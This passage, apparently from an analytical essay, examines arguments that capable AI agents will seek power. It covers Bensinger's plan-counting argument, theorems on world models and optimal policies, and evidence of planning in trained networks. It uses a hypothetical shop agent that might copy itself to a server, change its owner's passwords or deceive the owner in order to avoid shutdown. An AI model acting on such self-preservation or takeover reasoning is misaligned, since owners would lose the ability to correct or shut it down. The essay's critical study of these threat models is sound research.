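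$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{safe})}$$

The first ratio on the right describes how the agent chooses, while the second, with only two plans available, depends on how often each plan works in the world. If the harmful plan works 90% of the time and the safe plan 80%, the second ratio is 1.125, so the observer learns very little from a success about which plan the agent used. An agent that picks the harmful plan 1% of the time will have used it in about 1.1% of its successes. If the safe plan works only 30% of the time, this rises to 2.9%.

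Bensinger has much harder tasks in mind. If the safe plan works one time in a million, the second ratio is 900,000, and the same agent will have used the harmful plan in more than 99.9% of its successes. But that agent almost never succeeds. It picks the harmful plan in one attempt out of a hundred, and nearly all of the other 99 fail without hurting anyone. So even very strong success-conditioned convergence doesn't mean that an agent which attempts the task will probably do harm. To conclude that, one also needs to know how often the agent picks harmful plans, or have reason to expect that developers will keep changing the agent until it succeeds.

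### Gas in two containers

A commenter on Turner's essay agreed that how a plan is chosen matters in principle but thought this left the interesting question open. Suppose two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door. When somebody closes the door, the left container almost never has more than 55% of the particles. The usual explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. With 100 particles the chance is about 14%, with 10,000 it is about 1 in $10^{23}$, and a real container holds vastly more.

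In principle, a person could track every particle and move the door quickly enough to let particles through in only one direction. The result therefore depends on how the person closes the door, just as Turner says that danger depends on how an AI picks a plan. But counting arrangements is still a good first explanation of what happens when an ordinary person closes the door. Similarly, the commenter wrote, if most computer programs of a certain length that lead to a whole-brain emulation also kill everyone, that might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI would kill everyone. The commenter took no firm position on whether it is, and said only that Turner needed to show more than that a safer way to choose is possible.

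Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the space of programs rather than the way people generate programs from it. He suggested the two of them might agree on the rest, since he also thought that psychology matters more for some tasks than for others, depending on the tax. In his essay, he had already proposed, as a reasonable conjecture, the weaker claim that if developers optimize hard for success, they will by default get systems that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many unsafe plans.

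The gas comparison works because the person's hand moves without regard to where the particles are. Developers, however, respond to what their systems do, training them to do some things and avoid others. Counting plans would be a good guide to a trained system only if this training had little effect on which successful plan the system picks. Turner's conjecture is more useful than the original claim because it is about training and can turn out to be false.

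### How large the tax is on real tasks

Ngo tested Wentworth's argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The wording of the argument fits all of them equally well, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. We can't tell from the argument where, among the tasks in between, it starts to apply.

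Another commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* proposed that a task's safety depends mostly on how easy it is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. On this view, the Riemann hypothesis and a billion-dollar company are both hard, but only the company is closely connected to the rest of the world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at two or ten times that.

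The answer also depends on what the AI can output. One commenter compared two ways of asking for a cancer cure. If the output is a chemical mixture to inject into patients, a power-seeking solution would have to be something like a mixture of tiny robots that take over society to do medical research. Such a mixture is possible, but it needs so many coordinated parts that ordinary drugs make up far more of the successful mixtures. Even the bad answers would mostly be drugs that kill the patient along with the cancer. If the output is instead a computer program running on a server, the program has to gain considerable influence before it can treat anybody, and gaining more is then a small step. The shop agent is like the program because it already works through people and money.

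Searching for a safe plan could also take a very long time. Suppose one plan in ten billion is good and a person needs ten hours to judge each one. Finding a good one by checking plans at random would take about 11 million years of work. A more hopeful commenter replied that nobody would search that way. Developers can train a model on people's comparisons between plans and use it to guide the search, as researchers did when they taught a simulated robot to backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked better. Others doubted that this would work when each judgment takes ten hours and the plans concern something as complicated as curing cancer.

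### Which plans a trained system is likely to pick

Turner said Bensinger's argument contains a hidden assumption about psychology. That is a little unfair to the post as a whole, because Bensinger states the assumption in his next numbered point. He wrote that machine learning is on track to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he added in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He also wrote that a safe AI would need machinery that draws from a much narrower set of plans, which is close to Turner's $f_{\text{safe}}$. They agree that such a system is possible, but Bensinger thinks nobody knows how to build it.

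People argued about this assumption in the comments under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected that any training process can be described as random sampling with some bias, so the phrase is uninformative until someone specifies the bias and how it differs from the bias in human learning. He saw no reason to think that training a neural network amounts to weighting plans by their length in a formal language. Another commenter asked why it isn't enough that the biases differ at all. Pope answered that people's biases differ too, without making them all mortal enemies, and that networks trained on human writing pick up some human biases. His critics thought the burden of proof was on anyone who expects this to make AI safe.

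How people use a system can also change the distribution of plans. A commenter noted that people could ask a model to predict how a human would carry out a task and then follow that plan. Bensinger would then have to argue that the plans an AI expects humans to make are dangerous, and those are very different from the full set of plans that work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), suggested intervening even earlier. If developers could control which plans an AI considers, they might be able to remove takeover plans before the AI compares them with others.

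Developers could measure part of this by giving an agent many versions of the shop, in which the harmful plan leads by 1, 10 or 60 points, and recording how often the agent chooses it. The results would show whether training had produced something closer to the success-maximizer, the bargainer or the agent that rejects harm, at least for shops. They may not extend to whole-brain emulation because, according to Bensinger's post, almost everything people want from the AI in novel scientific work lies outside what it met in training.

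## Whether success on long tasks requires a model of means and ends

An agent can choose between a safe plan and a harmful one only if it can predict, at least roughly, where each would lead. A competent agent may not need to make such predictions. In a 1991 essay, *Intelligence without representation*, Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently by simply reacting to what it senses. A shop agent of this kind would respond well to every situation without a model of how one situation leads to another. But in *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design.

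### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to a controlled Markov process, a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. A transition probability $p$ is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events such as a permanent shutdown, so a real shop doesn't meet it.

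A simple goal is to bring about any one of a set of situations, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of simple goals to be achieved in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of simple goals in it. For example, "restock, then sell out, then restock again" has a depth of three. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them.

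The agent is a policy $\pi$ that takes the history so far and a goal $\psi$ and returns an action. It doesn't have to be perfect. For every composite goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best chance that any policy could have:

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

An agent with a failure rate $\delta$ of 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues proved that somebody who only watches such an agent's choices can estimate every transition probability $p$, with an error of at most

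$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The guarantee gets tighter as the agent improves and can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent gives the same guarantee if its goals are about 100 times as deep.

### Ten orders from a cheap supplier

Suppose that whenever the shop runs low on stock, an order from the cheap supplier has a 70% chance of arriving on time. The owner doesn't know this figure but can learn it by giving the agent a bet as its goal. The agent must either email the word "few" and then have at most $k$ of its next ten orders arrive on time, or email "many" and have more than $k$ arrive on time. It has no influence over the supplier, so it can only pick the more likely side and place the orders. The goal has a depth of 21, with one step for the email and two for each order.

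If $X$ is the number of orders that arrive on time, the chance of winning with "few" is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{10}{r}\, 0.7^{r}\, 0.3^{10-r}$$

The owner repeats the bet for each $k$ from 0 to 10 and notes where the agent first answers "few".

| $k$ | Chance of winning with "few" | Chance of winning with "many" | Best possible agent | Agent with $\delta$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
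| 5 | 15% | 85% | many | many |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | many | either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | few | either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | few | few |

The best possible agent switches at 7, so the owner estimates the chance at 70%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 60% and 80%. Both agents' estimates are within the theorem's error limits, which are about 14 percentage points for the first agent and 20 for the second. The first estimate was exactly right partly by luck, since the best agent would also switch at 7 if the true chance were 73%. With 100 orders instead of ten, the limit for the best agent falls to less than 5 points.

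The method misses rare events. An event that happens on only 1% of attempts will probably not happen in ten attempts, so the best agent answers "few" from the start, as it would if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that sometimes fails or has limited depth doesn't need to learn such transitions. The calculation under Soares's post had a similar gap for rare obstacles.

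The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only the next step. Suppose the owner asks only which supplier is more likely to deliver the next order. The agent gives the same answer whether the two suppliers' chances are 70% and 95% or 10% and 11%, so it needs to know which is better but not by how much. In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues use the extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. The longer bets reveal more because they make the agent compare the supplier's chance of delivering with a number that the owner can vary. Greenblatt's proposal to rate an agent's work hour by hour would not create a next-step agent in this sense, because an hour of running a shop contains many steps.

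Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from random wandering. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 after 500 steps of wandering with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 after 10,000 steps with goals of depth 200. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate. These agents had an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model, but not that models form in agents built without one.

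### A model that the agent never consults

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. In the supplier example, an agent that looked up its answer in a table, with "many" for 0 to 6 and "few" for 7 to 10, would win as often as any agent could. The owner can infer the 70% from the table, but the agent never uses that figure to plan.

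A table of responses for a whole year in the shop would be far too large to store, like the complete plan that Soares imagined. An agent of realistic size has to compute its responses. It can do so by predicting the consequences of several actions and comparing them, but there may be other ways. A theorem in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) starts from the fact that a world model computes its predictions from the inputs, so they add no new evidence. A rule that goes straight from the same inputs to a decision could in principle do equally well. The theorem doesn't account for the size of the network, though, and the direct rule might need a much larger one.

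In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth states the stronger claim as an open problem. He asks for a proof that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process, meaning a distinct part that takes in a goal and returns a plan. He wouldn't accept a proof that the system only behaves as if it had these parts, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues wouldn't qualify. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a proof.

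A commenter replied by describing an agent that would be hard to separate in this way. It starts with a plan, samples many possible models of the world, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. It should reach the same plan as an agent that first forms its beliefs and then searches for a plan, but it never stores those beliefs. The commenter thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient agents do keep beliefs and search separate. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post that summarizes an argument by a writer called beren, gives a reason to doubt that they do. Developers often prefer networks that learn a policy directly because most of the computation needed to work out what to do happens during training, and the network then needs little computation to act. But these networks are less general, since a policy that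 suits one reward may do very badly under another.

### Plans inside trained networks

Even without a proof, researchers can look for planning inside a trained network. The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning. Its designers had not given it a separate model of the puzzle or a search procedure. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and those sequences influenced what it did.

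The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. These worked far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network dropped some that were blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans improved.

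The researchers then changed the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the squares of the short route, and a pattern pointing toward the long route at the start of that route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% with random patterns of similar strength. They did the same with a box's route in another 200 levels and succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns. This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

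Earlier evidence came from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines the network with an explicit search through possible moves. They switched off the search and used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

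To find where the network stored important information, the researchers replaced its activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this at the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, replacing the activity at other squares had much less effect. A probe could also identify the correct third move with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

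The chess result is weaker evidence for the premise than it seems. Leela's developers trained the network to reproduce the move preferences of an explicit search, so it may have learned to look ahead because it was copying a program that did. The Sokoban network was not trained to imitate a search, so it is the better example of planning that arises from success at a task.

Language models also prepare for words that they haven't yet written. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, using a more readable substitute for parts of the network. *How a LLM thinks*, an overview of that research, describes the model picking the rhyming word at the beginning of a line and then writing the line to lead up to it. After a line ending in "night", for instance, it might choose "light" before writing anything else. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested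 many more language models with simpler methods and found mechanisms similar to those in Haiku. Altering a model's internal activity could change which rhyme it produced or which answer it gave to a question.

A model whose basic training is to predict the next word chooses means to fit an end, on a small scale, when it picks a rhyme and then builds a line around it. But a line of verse takes only a few words, and nothing interferes with it. The verse experiments don't test whether a model can keep pursuing a purpose for a year while suppliers fail and customers complain, as the shop agent must.

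### A winning move that the network does not play

A network can also look ahead correctly and then choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move Leela's network would have played if its computation had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network had the correct solution partway through but ended up choosing another move. Some were checkmates that need only one step of look-ahead.

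The look-ahead was working. When the researchers repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, they found the same kinds of traces of the correct future moves. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. In later layers it increasingly favored safe positions over aggressive ones, which is usually a good rule in chess but fails in the rare position where giving up a piece wins the game. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from this preference, it played the correct move in 72% of the puzzles.

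The shop agent must go through the same stages before its world model leads it to seek power. Its policy might encode the fact that a copy on a rented server would raise the chance of reaching $40,000, but the agent may never consult that fact. If it does, it may still reject the copy, out of a habit like Leela's caution or because it doesn't want to deceive the owner. As Richens and colleagues observe, an accurate world model can guide an agent toward any well-defined objective, so the shop agent could use the same predictions to hand over smoothly to its replacement.

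The shop's owner might welcome an override like Leela's. But the recovered puzzles show that a network can keep a solution it doesn't act on, and that a fairly simple change can make the network use it. So even if the owner has never seen the agent copy itself, the agent may be able to work out why copying would help.

### How broad the tasks have to be

The theorem does not require an agent to be good at every possible goal, but it does require bets that cover the whole environment, and these are unusual tasks. For each transition, the proof uses one bet for each value of $k$. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, that is about 20,000 bets if each involves ten attempts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided their failure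 rate is below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could toss a coin on every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes notes that in the extended proof, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing the right side of the bet and then moving at random until it has made enough attempts. The agent needs to know the odds, but not how to get anywhere efficiently. If speed also counted, the result might no longer hold.

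An agent with only one goal needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that, in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, the best policy for a single reward gives an observer $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The policy therefore carries some information about the environment, but far less than a complete model.

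The shop agent has one goal but has to reach it through a year of changes, which is the kind of breadth Soares's argument was about. Richens and colleagues discuss an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that fits this kind of breadth better. An agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what, which takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a stable world. Suppose good reviews and high sales tend to come in the same week. In a stable market, the agent only has to know that they go together. If the review site closes, it has to know whether the reviews led to the sales or the sales led to the reviews.

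This supports a limited version of the premise. An agent that can pursue many goals, or keep pursuing one as its environment changes, must have learned a good deal about the effects of its actions, but an agent that does one narrow job under steady conditions may succeed by following rules. Some trained networks use what they have learned to plan, but nobody has proved that competence requires planning.

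Even a broad agent needs to draw only the distinctions that its tasks test. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average rather than on every goal. Part of the possible error shrinks as the goals get deeper, but another part depends on how far the agent falls short of the best on average, and it remains however deep the goals are. An agent that can't see everything also needs a memory that separates histories with different prospects. The shop agent, for example, might have to remember that one supplier has been late twice, even if both suppliers' latest emails look the same.

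Running a shop well tests what an agent knows about suppliers, prices and customers, but it tests what the agent knows about its own replacement only if replacement comes up in the work and affects the results. A language model could still know a great deal about being replaced, because people have written about it at length. That knowledge would come from its training text, so a model that was worse at running the shop could learn it from the same text.

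## What theorems about optimal policies prove

An agent may know how to keep its job and still have no reason to do so, depending on its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals would give an agent such a reason, and a few later researchers tried to turn the argument into mathematics. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an early attempt from 2015, in which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe. The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. Turner, the lead author, also wrote the later criticism of Bensinger's argument about plans.

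### States, rewards and patience

The theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Like the environments that Richens and colleagues studied, it has a finite number of states, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. The model adds a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number, and allows states that the agent can never leave, such as permanent shutdown.

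An agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on collects

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future reward, from almost none beyond its next state when $\gamma$ is near 0 to almost as much as the present when $\gamma$ is near 1. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total of discounted reward, on average, from every state. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is this average total when the agent starts from $s$.

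In the shop in August, for example, the agent can either hand over its passwords, which leads to shutdown, or keep running. If it keeps running, it can settle permanently into one of several situations, such as selling only online or selling mostly from a market stall. The reward function could be anything and need not relate to profit.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. If each reward function represents a goal, then an agent has more power in a state from which it could do well, on average, by many different reward functions:

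$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_R$ means an average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in that state and can't change what it earns there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

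Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent has no choices left, so it gets the shutdown state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can rest in either of two states, it picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10. Power also depends on whether the agent can stay in each state. If a very patient agent could rest in only one of two states and had to leave the other after every visit, its power would be about 0.58 instead of 0.67.

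These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only one reward function, and it rewards only shutdown, then shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems are based on counting the ways to assign any reward function's values to the states. For example, if the values are 10, 5 and 0, and the states are shutdown, online sales and the market stall, there are six arrangements. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining four. So staying on is best in two-thirds of the arrangements.

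Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever reward numbers one starts with, it holds in at least as many arrangements of those numbers as the reverse does. They apply the same test to distributions over reward functions. The test counts every arrangement equally, but they note in a footnote that people may be much more likely to specify some arrangements than others.

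The first of two results is that if state $s$ has at least as many options as state $s'$, it has at least as much power for most distributions, however patient the agent is. An option is a possible future, recorded as how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. State $s$ has at least as many options as $s'$ if swapping the names of some states would make every useful future of $s'$ appear among the futures of $s$.

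The other result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If one action leads to a region that contains a renamed copy of the region behind another action, the first action is optimal at least as often across the rearrangements. This result requires the two regions to be separate in the right way, and Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy. They also proved a version that fits many more environments, for perfectly patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one particular resting state. It may still pass through that state on the way to another, but it can't leave a permanent shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

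The optimal action can lead to a state with less power. Turner and colleagues give a small map where one turn leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With independent random rewards, the second turn is optimal two-thirds of the time, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. Similarly, a shop agent that spent the spring learning to run every kind of business might sell less, even though it would have more options.

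### One shutdown state and N ways to carry on

Suppose the shop agent is perfectly patient and can either shut down or enter a room with $N$ resting states. It can stay in any of these for good. Rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Since only the long-run average matters, the agent heads for the resting state with the highest reward and stays there. There are $N+1$ candidates, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

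$$P(\text{avoids shutdown}) = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

The agent avoids shutdown with probability 2/3 when $N = 2$ and 9/10 when $N = 9$. These probabilities hold only if the agent is patient. An agent that looked only at its next state would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the entrance to the room, and would choose shutdown half the time regardless of the room's size.

The result also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Suppose the nine resting states are nine product lines, and a second modeler also records which of ten colors the packaging has. $N$ is now 90, and the probability of avoiding shutdown rises to almost 99%, although the shop and the agent haven't changed. The extra states raise the probability only because the calculation treats the rewards for red and blue packaging as unrelated.

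Rewards could also depend on the whole year's events instead of on one state at a time. Suppose the agent sends one of five messages at every step, the world responds predictably, and each complete year of correspondence has its own independent reward. The same number of possible years then follows each first message, so an email that rents a server is no more likely to be the best start than an email that thanks a customer. Shutdown is still less likely to be optimal if it ends the correspondence early, because fewer possible years follow it, but optimal policies have no general tendency to gather resources.

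Turner and colleagues did not prove that competence at long tasks brings a drive for resources and power. They conjectured that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, that real-world agents usually can't observe everything, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

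### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

An optimal policy for the real world would require an impractical amount of computation, so a theorem about optimal policies may well not apply to any system that people build. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

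Their simplest example is a basic version of Pac-Man, where a left turn means death by ghost and a right turn leads to a cherry or an apple. If the settings are rewards and they make the process choose death, swapping the rewards for death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping the rewards for death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each choice of settings that leads to death thus corresponds to two that lead to survival.

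In general, let $f(B \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a process with settings $\theta$ ends in a set of outcomes $B$. Suppose that whenever the process prefers $A$ to $B$, there are $n$ rearrangements of its settings that reverse the preference, and that no two cases produce the same new settings. Then, counting over all the rearrangements $\theta'$ of any starting $\theta$,

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta' : f(A \mid \theta') > f(B \mid \theta')\}$$

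When the shop agent chooses by reward between shutdown and nine resting states, $n$ is nine. For every setting that leads it to shut down, at least nine lead it to stay on, which matches the 9/10 above.

The condition covers any process that decides by the expected utility of outcomes, and even one that picks an outcome at random. The random process "tends to survive" only because it survives in two of the three outcomes. So the theorem is about how often a process ends up with many options, which can happen without an instrumental drive. The theorem doesn't apply to a process that always chooses death, because that process is not retargetable.

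The function $f$ can also be an entire training run, which brings this closer to learned systems. The settings are then the reward function that developers supply, and the outcome is what the trained policy does. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to produce policies that leave the first room, whatever reward developers choose, so it can't be retargeted toward the other rooms. A better algorithm can find both the key in the first room and a sword beyond it. If it produces a policy that stays in the first room because the key is worth more, training with the two values swapped produces one that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because people want methods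 that work for many tasks. They therefore expected power-seeking tendencies to appear as training improved.

The prediction depends on what the settings describe. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five actions and will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. If the process chooses an action by its immediate reward, most arrangements of the rewards lead to one of the other four actions, and the player dies. If it chooses by where the player ends up, most arrangements lead down the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli therefore list retargetability over actions among the cases where their results are less worrying, along with aligned AI and AI that isn't retargetable at all.

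For a language model, the settings could be the prompt. A model passes Christiano's test if it is as good at bringing about Y as it is at bringing about X, and a model that passes is retargetable by changing the prompt. But owners don't choose prompts at random from all the rearrangements of what they want. And if training has made a model refuse to copy itself to another server whatever the prompt, nobody can retarget it to that outcome by prompting. A developer can therefore make a system useful for many tasks without making it retargetable toward everything it is able to do.

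### Turner's later cautions

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay about arguments that AI threatens human survival, Turner (2024) regrets the thousands of hours misdirected into proving theorems about power-seeking. A footnote describes both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments."

One reason is that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained network may produce behavior that earned high reward without aiming at reward itself, so the optimal policy for profit may be a poor guide to what the shop agent does in August, even if developers trained it on profit. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this general point in a 2022 footnote.

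The essay also includes a long passage by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that explains why counting possibilities fails to predict what training finds. A network can learn to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples, even though vastly more functions fit those examples and get nearly all other sums wrong than fit them and get most other sums right. Counting would predict that the network only memorizes its examples. Belrose and Pope were attacking a different argument, that training will probably produce AI that secretly plots against its developers because there are so many goals such an AI could have. But their example applies to any inference from "most possibilities have this property" to "training will probably produce something with this property".

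Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people shouldn't count functions but said they could instead count the settings of a network's parameters that produce each function. Turner replied that nobody understands networks well enough to do this. The power-seeking theorems are even further from counting parameter settings, since they count rearrangements of rewards.

None of this makes the theorems false, and Turner did not extend the criticism to every kind of training. A commenter asked about training an AI on results for an extremely long time, until it learns to pursue particular outcomes in many circumstances. Turner answered that this could be a very bad idea, though it wouldn't obviously end in disaster. Developers who want an agent to run a shop for a year may well train it this way.

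### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would take enough power to disempower humanity. The conjecture about resources is meant to connect the two, but it has not been proved. It is also unclear whether disempowering people would keep options open. Gallow, whose own analysis finds some tendency to preserve options, points out that it could remove some by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

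Thorstad adds that power in Turner's sense is just being in a good position to achieve one's goals. An agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea would want that too.

The best reply to Thorstad's objection is that people control whether the agent is shut down. An agent can't guarantee that it will avoid shutdown while its owner can still shut it down, so it must take at least that much control away from the owner. If the shop agent changes the passwords in August, the owner has lost power over the shop. But the agent could also keep its job by raising profits or by making an honest case to the owner, and these also count as avoiding shutdown under the theorem. To conclude that agents will lock out their owners, one must also assume that taking control is the surest method and that the agent will accept its drawbacks. Concluding that agents will disempower humanity requires a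 further argument about scale. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents. Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorems as proof of catastrophe, but it doesn't undermine the result about shutdown.

### A large harmless place to go

Thorstad also objects to the way the argument counts reward functions. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, with the states renamed. By the same theorem, going to Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions. For example, if there were nine resting states outside and 81 in Dreamland, each with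 an independent random reward, the best one would be in Dreamland 90% of the time.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which gives developers an easy fix for the danger. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one flock of sheep and counting another. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but notes that it abandons the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. If 81 states can be worth no more than one, the number of states outside is also weak evidence of what an agent would choose.

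Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of training in *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests a better answer. Rewards there depend on the items the player is carrying, so a thousand screens with the same items count as one outcome, however different they look. On this approach, Dreamland would count as a single outcome for any agent whose goals concern suppliers, customers and money, because nothing that happens inside affects these. The world outside would still offer many outcomes, and most rearrangements of the agent's goals would again favor staying out of Dreamland.

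There is also a simpler reason not to rely on Dreamland as a fix. An agent that leaves for Dreamland in March will not make $40,000 by December, so developers who want success at long tasks will train that tendency away. The agents that remain will be those whose goals keep them in the outside world, at least until the work is done.

The better answer, however, needs an assumption about which features of the world an agent's goals depend on, and the theorems appealed to people partly because they seemed to assume so little. The assumption can also favor shutdown. If the shop agent's goal depends only on whether it did as the owner asked, then once the owner asks for a handover, a thousand ways of staying on all count as the same failure. Dreamland therefore doesn't refute the claim that shutdown frustrates many goals, but it shows that counting states can't establish the claim without an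 account of what the goals are about.

### Rearranged values and the values that training gives

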